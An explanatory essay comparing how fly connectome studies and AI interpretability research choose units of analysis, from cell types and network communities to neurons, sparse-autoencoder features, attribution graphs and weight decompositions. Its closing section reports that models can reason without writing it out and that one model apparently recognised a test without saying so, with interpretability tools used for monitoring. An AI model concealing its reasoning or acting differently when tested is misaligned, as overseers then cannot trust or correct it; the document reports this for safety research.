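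The clusters are less useful for explaining how a behaviour works, because knowing a cell type's cluster isn't enough to know its role. DNp10 and AN06B002 are both in the postural control cluster, but they seem to have opposite effects. DNp10 makes the fly extend its legs for landing. AN06B002 receives signals from sensory neurons in the legs and can inhibit DNp10. This inhibition may stop the extension once a leg touches a surface.

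### Thirteen networks

The BANC team also divided the nervous system into 13 networks, this time by grouping densely connected neurons. They applied spectral clustering with the graph Laplacian to 50,568 individual neurons, excluding sensory neurons, effector neurons and neurons entirely within the optic lobes. This method favours dense groups, so the networks are communities in the strict sense.

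The team chose the number 13, rather than having the algorithm determine it, because that number gave a suitably coarse division that mostly agreed with visible boundaries in a two-dimensional plot of the neurons.

Many of the networks span the brain and the nerve cord. Vision and smell each have separate left and right networks, because relatively few connections link the two sides. The networks therefore separate neurons of the same type on opposite sides of the brain, whereas the 17 clusters keep them together.

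The two groupings also differ for ascending and descending neurons, with most of the 17 clusters split between two or three networks. These neurons have a larger share of their partners outside their own network than other neurons do, and descending neurons make up a disproportionate share of the links between networks. A partition into communities has to assign each of these neurons to one network even though it connects to others. Grouping them by similar partners works better because it doesn't require most of a neuron's partners to be in its own group.

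Ten of the 13 networks have above-median influence on at least one group of effector neurons. The exceptions are the central complex network, which handles navigation, and the two olfactory networks, which include most of the mushroom body. The team concludes that control of behaviour is spread across many networks, and that the three exceptions "supervise" certain actions without being necessary for most behaviour.

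The low scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Influence falls with each connection along a route, so a region many connections away from the muscles will score low even if nothing downstream overrides its output. The team also cites experiments in which disrupting the central complex or mushroom body had limited and specific effects on behaviour. These are better evidence because they don't depend on the influence scores.

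The BANC networks only partly match the communities that Kunin and colleagues found in the hemibrain. Their algorithm separated the fan-shaped body from the ellipsoid body even when it returned only eight communities. The BANC networks combine these regions, and spectral clustering separates them only when it is set to return more than 13 groups. The mushroom body is a separate community in the hemibrain, but in BANC it shares the olfactory networks with the antennal lobe.

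The mismatch may come from differences in the flies, the algorithms or the parts of the nervous system that the two studies used. Errors in the BANC map may also contribute. Its software detected about 37 output synapses per Kenyon cell, compared with around 200 in FlyWire, which could make the mushroom body look less densely connected than it is.

### The inputs to one neuron

Community detection can also organise the inputs to a single neuron. *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration* studies oviIN, which occurs once in each hemisphere and inhibits the neurons that start egg-laying. After a female mates, signals from her reproductive tract silence oviIN and allow egg-laying to begin. She also judges the firmness and taste of a surface before laying an egg, but nobody knows how this information reaches the egg-laying circuit.

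The right oviIN in the hemibrain connects with 943 cell types, the second-highest number of any neuron in the map. It receives input from 536 of these types, whereas the median neuron receives input from 16. Only about 3% of its input synapses come from other neurons in the known egg-laying circuit, and most of the types that contact it are uncharacterised.

Of the 32 cell types that make at least 100 synapses onto oviIN, 18 (56%) send more of their output to oviIN than to any other type. For APL, a large inhibitory neuron that regulates overall activity in the mushroom body, the share is only 4.3%. This suggests that oviIN receives several dedicated pathways, whereas APL receives input from many neurons whose main targets are other types. But ranking the input types by number of synapses doesn't show which of the 18 belong to the same pathway.

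The researchers applied RenEEL, using ordinary modularity, to the 1,832 neurons that contact the right oviIN and the connections among them. They found seven communities, each with 199 to 347 neurons and at least 111 cell types. The 18 types are spread across all seven communities, so there may be several parallel pathways into oviIN.

Some communities contain neurons with related functions. pC1d and pC1e, which promote aggression in females, are in the same community as three other aggression-related types. Most of the clock neurons that contact oviIN directly are in a community with a type from another brain region involved in daily rhythms. Associations like these suggest what uncharacterised types in the same communities might do.

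Another community contains FS1A, which carries signals from the fan-shaped body and is oviIN's strongest input. It also includes three little-known types, SMP386, SMP153 and SMP007, which receive input from the fan-shaped body neurons and connect strongly with oviIN in both directions. Signals from the fan-shaped body might therefore reach oviIN by two routes, directly through FS1A or through these three types. The community suggested where to look, but the researchers had to examine the connections between types to identify the two routes.

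This grouping appeared only because the researchers left out the rest of the brain. In the whole hemibrain, FS1A and SMP386 belong to different communities, because each connects more densely with other neurons in its own region. The two partitions agreed poorly at every resolution, scoring below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical. Whether two neurons share a community therefore depends heavily on which other neurons are in the graph. This makes communities a flexible tool for exploring data but a poor basis for a permanent list of parts.

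Some cell types also spanned more than one community. SMP007 has four neurons on the right side, and the algorithm put three in one community and one in another. The split could reflect a real difference among the four neurons, or noise. RenEEL gave similar results in 30 repeated runs, but weak inputs to oviIN often moved between communities.

The researchers give two more reasons to think the communities correspond to separate pathways. Neurons in the same community share more of their inputs from the rest of the brain than neurons in different communities do. Different communities also tend to contact different branches of oviIN, although three of them mainly use the same branches at the top of the brain. Both results are encouraging, but neurons that lie close together would probably share inputs and contact the same branches even if they had unrelated functions. The researchers don't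 claim to have found complete circuits, and their data came from only one fly.

If inputs to the same branch of oviIN act together, the most useful unit could be smaller than a neuron, as it was for CT1 in Lappalainen and colleagues' model.

### Subsystems for motion, objects and colour

Matsliah and colleagues built larger groups directly from cell types. After sorting the neurons of the optic lobe into 227 types, they combined the feature vectors of each type's neurons into one vector. They then clustered the types by Jaccard distance, as they had the individual neurons. A single cut through the resulting tree gave 16 clusters of two or more types and left three types ungrouped.

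The team relied mostly on well-studied types to interpret the clusters. For example, T2 and T3 respond to small objects, so the team proposed that the other types in their cluster also help to detect objects. The team combined related clusters into a motion subsystem, an object subsystem of 51 types and a colour subsystem of 91 types. Other clusters form channels that supply these subsystems with information about increases in light, decreases in light and overall brightness.

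The clusters group types that have similar partners, but many types in the same cluster also connect to one another. When the team used software to draw the wiring diagram with strongly connected types close together, types from the same cluster usually ended up near each other. The subsystems therefore have some properties of communities, even though the team didn't look for dense connections.

Neurons with similar connections can respond differently. L1 is in the cluster that carries information about increases in light, although it responds to decreases. The team explains that L1 inhibits its targets, so its effect on them resembles that of a neuron that excites them when light increases. The clustering used no information about excitation or inhibition, so it could not have distinguished the two cases.

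Matsliah and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed functions are hypotheses. The best-supported group is a separate orientation cluster containing the three Dm3 and three TmY types that Seung studied. However, Seung's successful prediction about Dm3 came from the spatial arrangement of its inputs, so it provides little evidence about the clustering.

Putting each type in exactly one group can obscure its strong connections to other groups, as it does for Mi4. Researchers traditionally assigned Mi4 to the motion pathway because it contacts the T4 motion detectors, but T4 receives only a small part of its output. The clustering put Mi4 in the colour subsystem, although it also has strong partners in the object subsystem and its strongest output goes to Mi9, in the brightness channel.

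But Mi4 is important to T4, because in Lappalainen and colleagues' model it supplies most of the slow inhibition that T4 uses to detect direction. A model built from only the motion subsystem and the channels that supply it would leave out Mi4, and its T4 neurons would probably detect direction poorly. A partition cannot show that a connection is minor for the sender but essential for the receiver.

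Matsliah and colleagues acknowledge that it is simplistic to give each type a single function. They measured how widely each type spreads its connections, using a quantity called perplexity. A type that divides its output synapses equally among 10 other types has an output perplexity of 10, and the value is lower if a few of those types receive most of the synapses. By this measure, TmY5a is the most widely connected type, while motion-related types generally score low. Researchers can use perplexity to identify hubs without assigning them to a subsystem.

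### Memories in individual synapses

For the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, even a cell type is too large a unit. Because their olfactory inputs are largely random, each odour activates a different set of Kenyon cells. When an odour coincides with a reward or punishment, dopamine neurons change the strength of the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto certain output neurons, and the memory depends on which synapses changed.

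Suppose 100 Kenyon cells of one type each have a connection of strength 1 to the same output neuron. Odour A activates cells 1 to 10, and odour B activates cells 11 to 20. If learning that odour A is harmful halves the strength of the connections from cells 1 to 10, the output neuron's response to odour A falls from 10 to 5, while its response to odour B stays at 10. The total connection strength from the Kenyon cell type to the output neuron falls from 100 to 95, but it would have fallen by the same amount if the fly had learned about odour B instead. An analyst who saw only the total could tell that something had changed, but not which odour the fly had learned about.

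Communities would not solve this problem, because Kenyon cells that respond to the same odour need not be densely connected to one another, and the same cell can respond to several odours. Even a complete wiring diagram of individual neurons may not be enough, because learning can change a synapse's strength without changing the number of synapses.

Cell types are still needed to describe how the fly learns. The BANC team traced a route from pain-sensing neurons in the legs to the dopamine neurons PPL101 and PPL102, which can change the inputs of the output neuron MBON20. This route determines what kind of event can cause those changes, while the individual synapses from Kenyon cells to MBON20 store them.

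### Position within a type

In the optic lobe, a neuron's wiring depends on its type and its position. Matsliah and colleagues compare the optic lobe to a convolutional network, an AI system that applies the same operation at every point in an image. In this comparison, a cell type corresponds to one operation, which its neurons apply at different points.

Position can also affect which types a neuron contacts. Matsliah and colleagues have a rule against dividing a type into upper and lower halves. This keeps the list of types short, but averaging connections across both halves would hide any difference between them.

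The nerve cord has a similar problem, because many of its types repeat in the segments that control the front, middle and hind legs. If the BANC team had counted partners only by type, a neuron that controls the front legs could have looked the same as one that controls the hind legs. The team therefore divided the types by segment before clustering the ascending and descending neurons.

In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a more gradual effect of position by testing whether the fly's wiring could produce an orientation map. In such maps, which are found in the visual cortex of cats and some other mammals, neurons that respond to similar orientations lie close together, and the preferred orientation changes gradually from place to place.

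They simulated the whole FlyWire brain with a spiking model and activated the L1, L2 and L3 neurons of the right eye as if the fly were looking at a dark bar. They repeated this with the bar at different angles to estimate each neuron's preferred orientation, the angle to which it responded most strongly. For each neuron, they located the columns that supply its direct input and drew an ellipse around them. The long axis of the ellipse differed from the neuron's preferred orientation by 13.7° on average, compared with 45° for random guesses. So in the simulation, a neuron's preferred orientation mostly follows from the arrangement of its inputs, as Seung had proposed for Dm3.

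Liew and colleagues then plotted the neurons' orientation preferences by position in the medulla and found that neurons with similar preferences tended to cluster. Averaging each neuron's preference with those of its neighbours produced smooth maps with "pinwheels", points around which the preferred orientation rotates. Pinwheels also occur in mammals, but averaging can produce them from random orientations. The clustering seen before averaging is therefore better evidence for a map than the pinwheels are.

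Liew and colleagues found 1,710 orientation-selective neurons of the Dm family in the outer medulla, but their original map of the region included at most 465 of them. They left out the three Dm3 types, which account for 1,245 of the neurons, and another type, Dm15, because the preferences of these neurons depend largely on their type. In an erratum, they report that the map is still visible when they include Dm3 and Dm15, although these types form a distinct band within it.

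For most of the orientation-selective neurons in this layer, cell type predicts preferred orientation well. Position may matter more for the rest, but the map pools neurons of several types, so it could partly reflect where each type is located. A more direct test would be whether neighbouring neurons of the same type have more similar preferences than distant ones.

The study is also a simulation and contains no new recordings. T4 and T5 neurons hardly responded in the model, although recordings from real flies show that they are sensitive to orientation. Liew and colleagues suggest that the stationary bars may have been too weak a stimulus. The model predicts that feedback from Dm9 makes the photoreceptors R7 and R8 selective for orientation. This is surprising for cells known mainly for detecting colour, and the map may misrepresent the feedback loop because FlyWire's software missed many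 photoreceptor synapses.

### How the larger groups use cell types

None of the four larger groupings in BANC, the egg-laying circuit or the optic lobe replaced cell types. Two of them combine types. The other two group individual neurons, but the researchers needed type labels to interpret the results.

| Grouping | Units grouped | Basis | Use of cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANC's 17 clusters | Types of ascending and descending neuron | Similar connections | Each cluster consists of whole types |
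| BANC's 13 networks | 50,568 neurons | Dense connections | Helped the team to name the networks |
| The seven communities of oviIN's inputs | 1,832 neurons | Dense connections | Suggested what the communities might do |
| Matsliah and colleagues' subsystems | 227 types | Similar connections | The types are the units |

The best unit depends on the question, even for a single behaviour. The descending neuron DNp42 makes a fly walk backwards, away from something harmful. Knowing that it belongs to BANC's threat-response cluster is enough to compare escape with walking or feeding, and to ask which of these behaviours can override the others.

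A researcher needs cell types to explain how a smell could stop the fly from retreating. BANC's wiring suggests that MBON20 inhibits DNp42, so an odour that activates MBON20 should make the fly less likely to back away. The BANC team expects MBON20 to respond to odours that the fly has not learned to associate with harm.

Predicting which odours a particular fly will back away from requires knowing the strengths of its individual Kenyon cells' synapses. Two flies with the same cell types and communities could back away from different odours because they have had different experiences.

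## How useful are neurons, features and clusters for analysing AI networks?

Researchers who study AI networks have far better data than fly researchers. They can read the exact strength of every connection, record every neuron on any input, and switch off any neuron without a genetic line. But a modern language model has billions of connections, so they still have to choose units to analyse. They have mainly tried single neurons, features (directions in the network's activity, each meant to stand for one concept) and clusters of neurons found by partitioning the graph of the network's weights.

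A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Almost all current models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A series of layers reads from this stream and adds to it. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Other layers, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), contain most of what researchers call neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its output back to the stream through another set of weights. The weights correspond roughly to synapses. A neuron's output on a particular input is called its activation.

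### Why one neuron can respond to cats and cars

Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this mismatch between neurons and concepts as a major obstacle to understanding language models.

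Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three things.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Clock | −1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to a cat and a car, so its activation alone can't distinguish them, but the two neurons' activations together can. A neuron in the next layer could detect cats by computing 0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2, which gives about 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a clock. If it outputs zero when the total is negative, it responds only to the cat.

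This works as long as the three things rarely appear together. When a cat and a car appear together, the two neurons' activations are 1 and 0, so the cat detector outputs only 0.5. When all three appear, neither neuron activates and every detector fails.

In this example, the network represents cats by the direction (0.5, 0.87), not by a single neuron. Sorting the two neurons into types or communities would not recover the three concepts, because no group of whole neurons represents only cats.

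### Transformers with few connections

One way around this problem is to train networks whose neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small models that continue Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This helps because a unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

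The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could perform it while all other units stayed fixed at their average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance. Removing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the network used them.

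The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, which determines whether to close it with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. This suggests that the circuit could mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as a list gets longer. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.05 for one open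 bracket over 20.

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. They also made it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. The error with long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability. These results are strong evidence for the circuit, because the team correctly predicted mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it.

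However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, some units still mixed several concepts.

To study existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect.

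*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, an even smaller unit. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in ordinary models are much easier to understand than the field had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that superposition caused the early examples of polysemantic neurons. Many of those examples came from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, retrained it at the same size on the same data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

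Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to how neurons develop during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what a person counts as one concept.

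In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large open model. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in one kind of MLP layer on each input, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that analysts can mostly ignore a neuron's weak responses, which are often the hardest to explain.

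AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and described each one in words. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a model could pick out text about Colorado from random passages even with a vague description such as "American places".

A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the maximum damage that replacing strong activations could repair. The descriptions therefore contain much of what matters about a neuron's strong responses, but less about its weak ones.

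*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

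Analysts who judged neurons only by their inputs may have overestimated how many are polysemantic. Fly researchers would have had a similar problem if they had sorted neurons by input alone. But a single neuron is too small a unit for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

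*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons for safety work. It reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons can therefore support causal experiments in ordinary models, at least for some behaviours.

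### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts are directions rather than neurons, an analyst needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this without being told which concepts to look for. It works as follows:

1. Run the AI model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point in the network. Each recording is a list of numbers, *x*.
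2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates a strength $a_i$ for each feature in a large dictionary. Any strength below a threshold becomes zero.
3. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the reconstruction accurate while using as few features as possible.

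A common way to express the goal of training is to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i,\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i a_i d_i$$

where the directions all have length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much this matters. Analysts then label each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

In the two-neuron example, a good autoencoder would have one feature for cats, one for cars and one for clocks. If a picture showed a cat, the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations (0.5, 0.87) with the cat feature at a strength of 1 and the others at zero.

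But the penalty can favour the wrong features. A cat and a car together give the activations (1, 0). The autoencoder could reconstruct these with the cat and car features at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. Adding a fourth feature for "cat and car", with the direction (1, 0), would reduce the penalty to λ. If cats and cars often appear together, training may favour the combined feature, even if the network treats them separately.

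A sparse autoencoder's good reconstruction of a network's activity is weak evidence that its features are the ones the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may differ from this artificial data, but researchers can't run the same check on real networks because nobody knows their true features.

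### From features to circuits

Features from a sparse autoencoder describe a network's activity at one point, but not how the network calculates it. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead used transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons. They used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

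Researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In the largest version for the 18-layer model, about 88 features were active per token. When these features replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, but the mismatch on the other half shows that the features miss an important part of the computation.

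To study a single prompt, the team added corrections that make the output match exactly, and held the attention patterns fixed. They then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of *s* on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two. If the strength of *s* is 2 and the connection is 0.3, the edge has a weight of 0.6. The total of the edges entering a feature determines whether it becomes active. Unlike an edge in a connectome, one in an attribution graph shows how much a connection contributed on one occasion.

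Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues added up the effects along all routes through the graph, using much the same series as the BANC team's influence score. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically made the graph ten times smaller and reduced the behaviour it explained by about 20%.

Such influence scores are easy to test in an AI network. The team switched off features one at a time and measured how much other features changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores, so the graph predicts the effects of interventions well but imperfectly.

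### Adding 36 and 59

For example, these graphs can explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the prompt "36+59=". One set of features represents the last digits, and another represents the approximate size of the numbers. The first set leads to features for a sum ending in 5 and the second to features for a sum of about 92, which together give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the features for the 6 in 36. The features for the size of the sum hardly changed, but the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would fail, but not always the exact answer.

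In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in the same model. Anthropic warns in its summary that the graphs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that each took a few hours of human effort to understand. The graphs also don't show why the attention layers copy information from one token and not another.

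The transcoder can introduce its own errors. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all made of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps in the model. When researchers changed a feature, the graph and the original model responded similarly one layer later, but they differed more with each further layer.

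A single, permanent table of connections between features would be useful, like the type-to-type matrix for cell types. Ameisen and colleagues calculated such connections and found many strong ones between unrelated features. Because millions of features share the same residual stream, two features that are never active together can have a strong connection that never affects the output.

Most of the connections made sense when the team considered only features active in simple addition problems. Taking into account how often features were active together also made the table more readable, but this can exaggerate connections that are nearly zero. So the wiring between features is much harder to interpret on its own than the wiring between cell types.

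### Grouping features into supernodes

Features can also be too small a unit. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features became active on "Digital", each representing the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the initial D mattered, and all three had positive connections to the same later features, so the researchers combined them by hand into one "supernode".

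Depending on the question, the team grouped features with similar inputs, outputs or effects into "supernodes". They also generally wanted the members of a supernode to strengthen one another, so supernodes have something in common with both cell types and communities. They tried clustering features automatically by their output directions and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

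Supernodes are less permanent than cell types because they depend on the prompt. The three "Digital" features belong together when the task is to write an acronym, but an analyst might need to separate them when the task is to copy the word with the right capital letters.

This flexibility makes it easier to draw a clear diagram, but it also gives the analyst more freedom to find a plausible explanation. One supernode for Michael Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Interventions are a useful safeguard. Switching off this supernode made "basketball" much less likely as the next word but had less effect on the separate features for "sport", as expected from the graph.

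Later work has automated some of the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to sort features into supernodes based on their descriptions. These supernodes score as well for interpretability as human-made ones. On questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state before naming its capital, the method produced a supernode for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. These questions have an obvious intermediate answer, so less familiar computations would be a harder test.

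### Features against simpler methods

If features are good units, they should also help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights chosen to separate labelled examples, here harmful and harmless prompts.

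The probes worked better than sparse autoencoders and took less compute. Because of this and related work, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also match sparse autoencoders at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving specific safety problems.

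These results are good evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence against using features as units of explanation. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, but they can use an autoencoder to find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. The graph for 36+59 also partly shows how the model reached its answer, which a probe doesn't do.

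Neurons are also an alternative to features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than raw neurons, even when they ignored the neurons' weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also ignored weak activations, but they had better tools for describing neurons and studied a different model, so we can't tell from the two results which unit is better.

### Clustering the weight graph

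Researchers have also applied community detection to AI networks. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its successor, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) by Filan and colleagues, looked for communities in the graph of a network's weights, ignoring each weight's direction and sign. They used spectral clustering with the graph Laplacian, as the BANC team later did to find its 13 networks. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and Filan and colleagues mostly used 12.

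To score the result, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{weight of edges leaving cluster } i}{\text{total degree of cluster } i}$$

A lower score means the clusters are more separate. In the earlier example of two P–Q–R–S chains, grouping by column gives an n-cut of 0 because no edge leaves a column. Grouping by type gives 2, the worst possible score for four groups, because every edge leaves its group. The method therefore favours communities over cell types, as modularity does.

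In these simple networks, neurons in the same layer don't connect to one another, so a set of neurons in one layer with the same inputs and outputs would get the worst possible score, even though it would resemble a cell type. To score well, a cluster has to include neurons from more than one layer.

Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The trained networks were often easier to divide than the shuffled ones, so their clusters were not just a result of a few large weights. The team also found ways to encourage clusters during training with little loss of accuracy. This is an early form of modular training, but the resulting clusters will not necessarily have understandable functions.

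*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses lesion tests to check whether the clusters matter to the network. The researchers silenced clusters of neurons and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from silencing random groups of the same size. Clusters based only on the weights were often more important than random groups.

The lesion tests are causal evidence that a group matters, but they do not show what it does. Lesioning a group would give the same result whether the group detected the edges of an object or adjusted the brightness of the whole image. The lesions also did not test a specific prediction made in advance, whereas Gao and colleagues tested one by fooling their model with long lists. So far, researchers have mostly used clusters to describe the structure of AI networks, and have used features and individual units to predict more precisely what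 a change will do.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, as clustering does, but doesn't assign each neuron to a group. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, look for components that meet three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
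- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little of the network as possible.

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose four weights we can split into two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the input is (1, 1), the layer's output is (4, 4), all of which comes from the first component. If the input is (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), all of which comes from the second. If the layer only ever receives these two inputs, each component handles one of them. Every weight is used for both inputs, so no way of sorting the four weights into separate groups would reveal this.

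*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires the network's output to stay correct whichever of the unimportant components are removed, as long as all the important ones remain. This is stricter than checking that the network still works when every unimportant component is missing, because the effects of some components could cancel out. If two components add 5 and −5 to an output, for example, removing both seems harmless even though removing one would change the result.

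Decomposing a large model takes a lot of computing power. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation by looking only for components that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a small language model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the model's full decomposition.

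In a larger model with 12 blocks of layers, Vigouroux and Sharkey found components for particular sequences of text that the model had memorised. They could delete or rewire these memories with negligible effects on other inputs. This is good causal evidence for the components, because changing a group of weights that did many jobs would have affected other inputs too. But a memorised sequence is probably easier to isolate than an ability that the model uses in many contexts.

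*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines this approach with features. It describes each component by the features it reads from the network's activity and those it writes back. The method works on models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Qwen-3-8B is much larger than the networks in the early clustering studies, but far smaller than the most capable models.

### Translating activity into text

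Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, and in the year before this December 2026 update the team shifted its focus towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

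Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more of what affects a model's behaviour. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

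*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. The tool consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns the activations at one token into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, much as in a sparse autoencoder, but the intermediate representation is ordinary text instead of a list of features.

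Anthropic used this tool to look for unwanted behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had identified its situation as a test without writing this in its output. Anthropic supported these findings with other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents with access to the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

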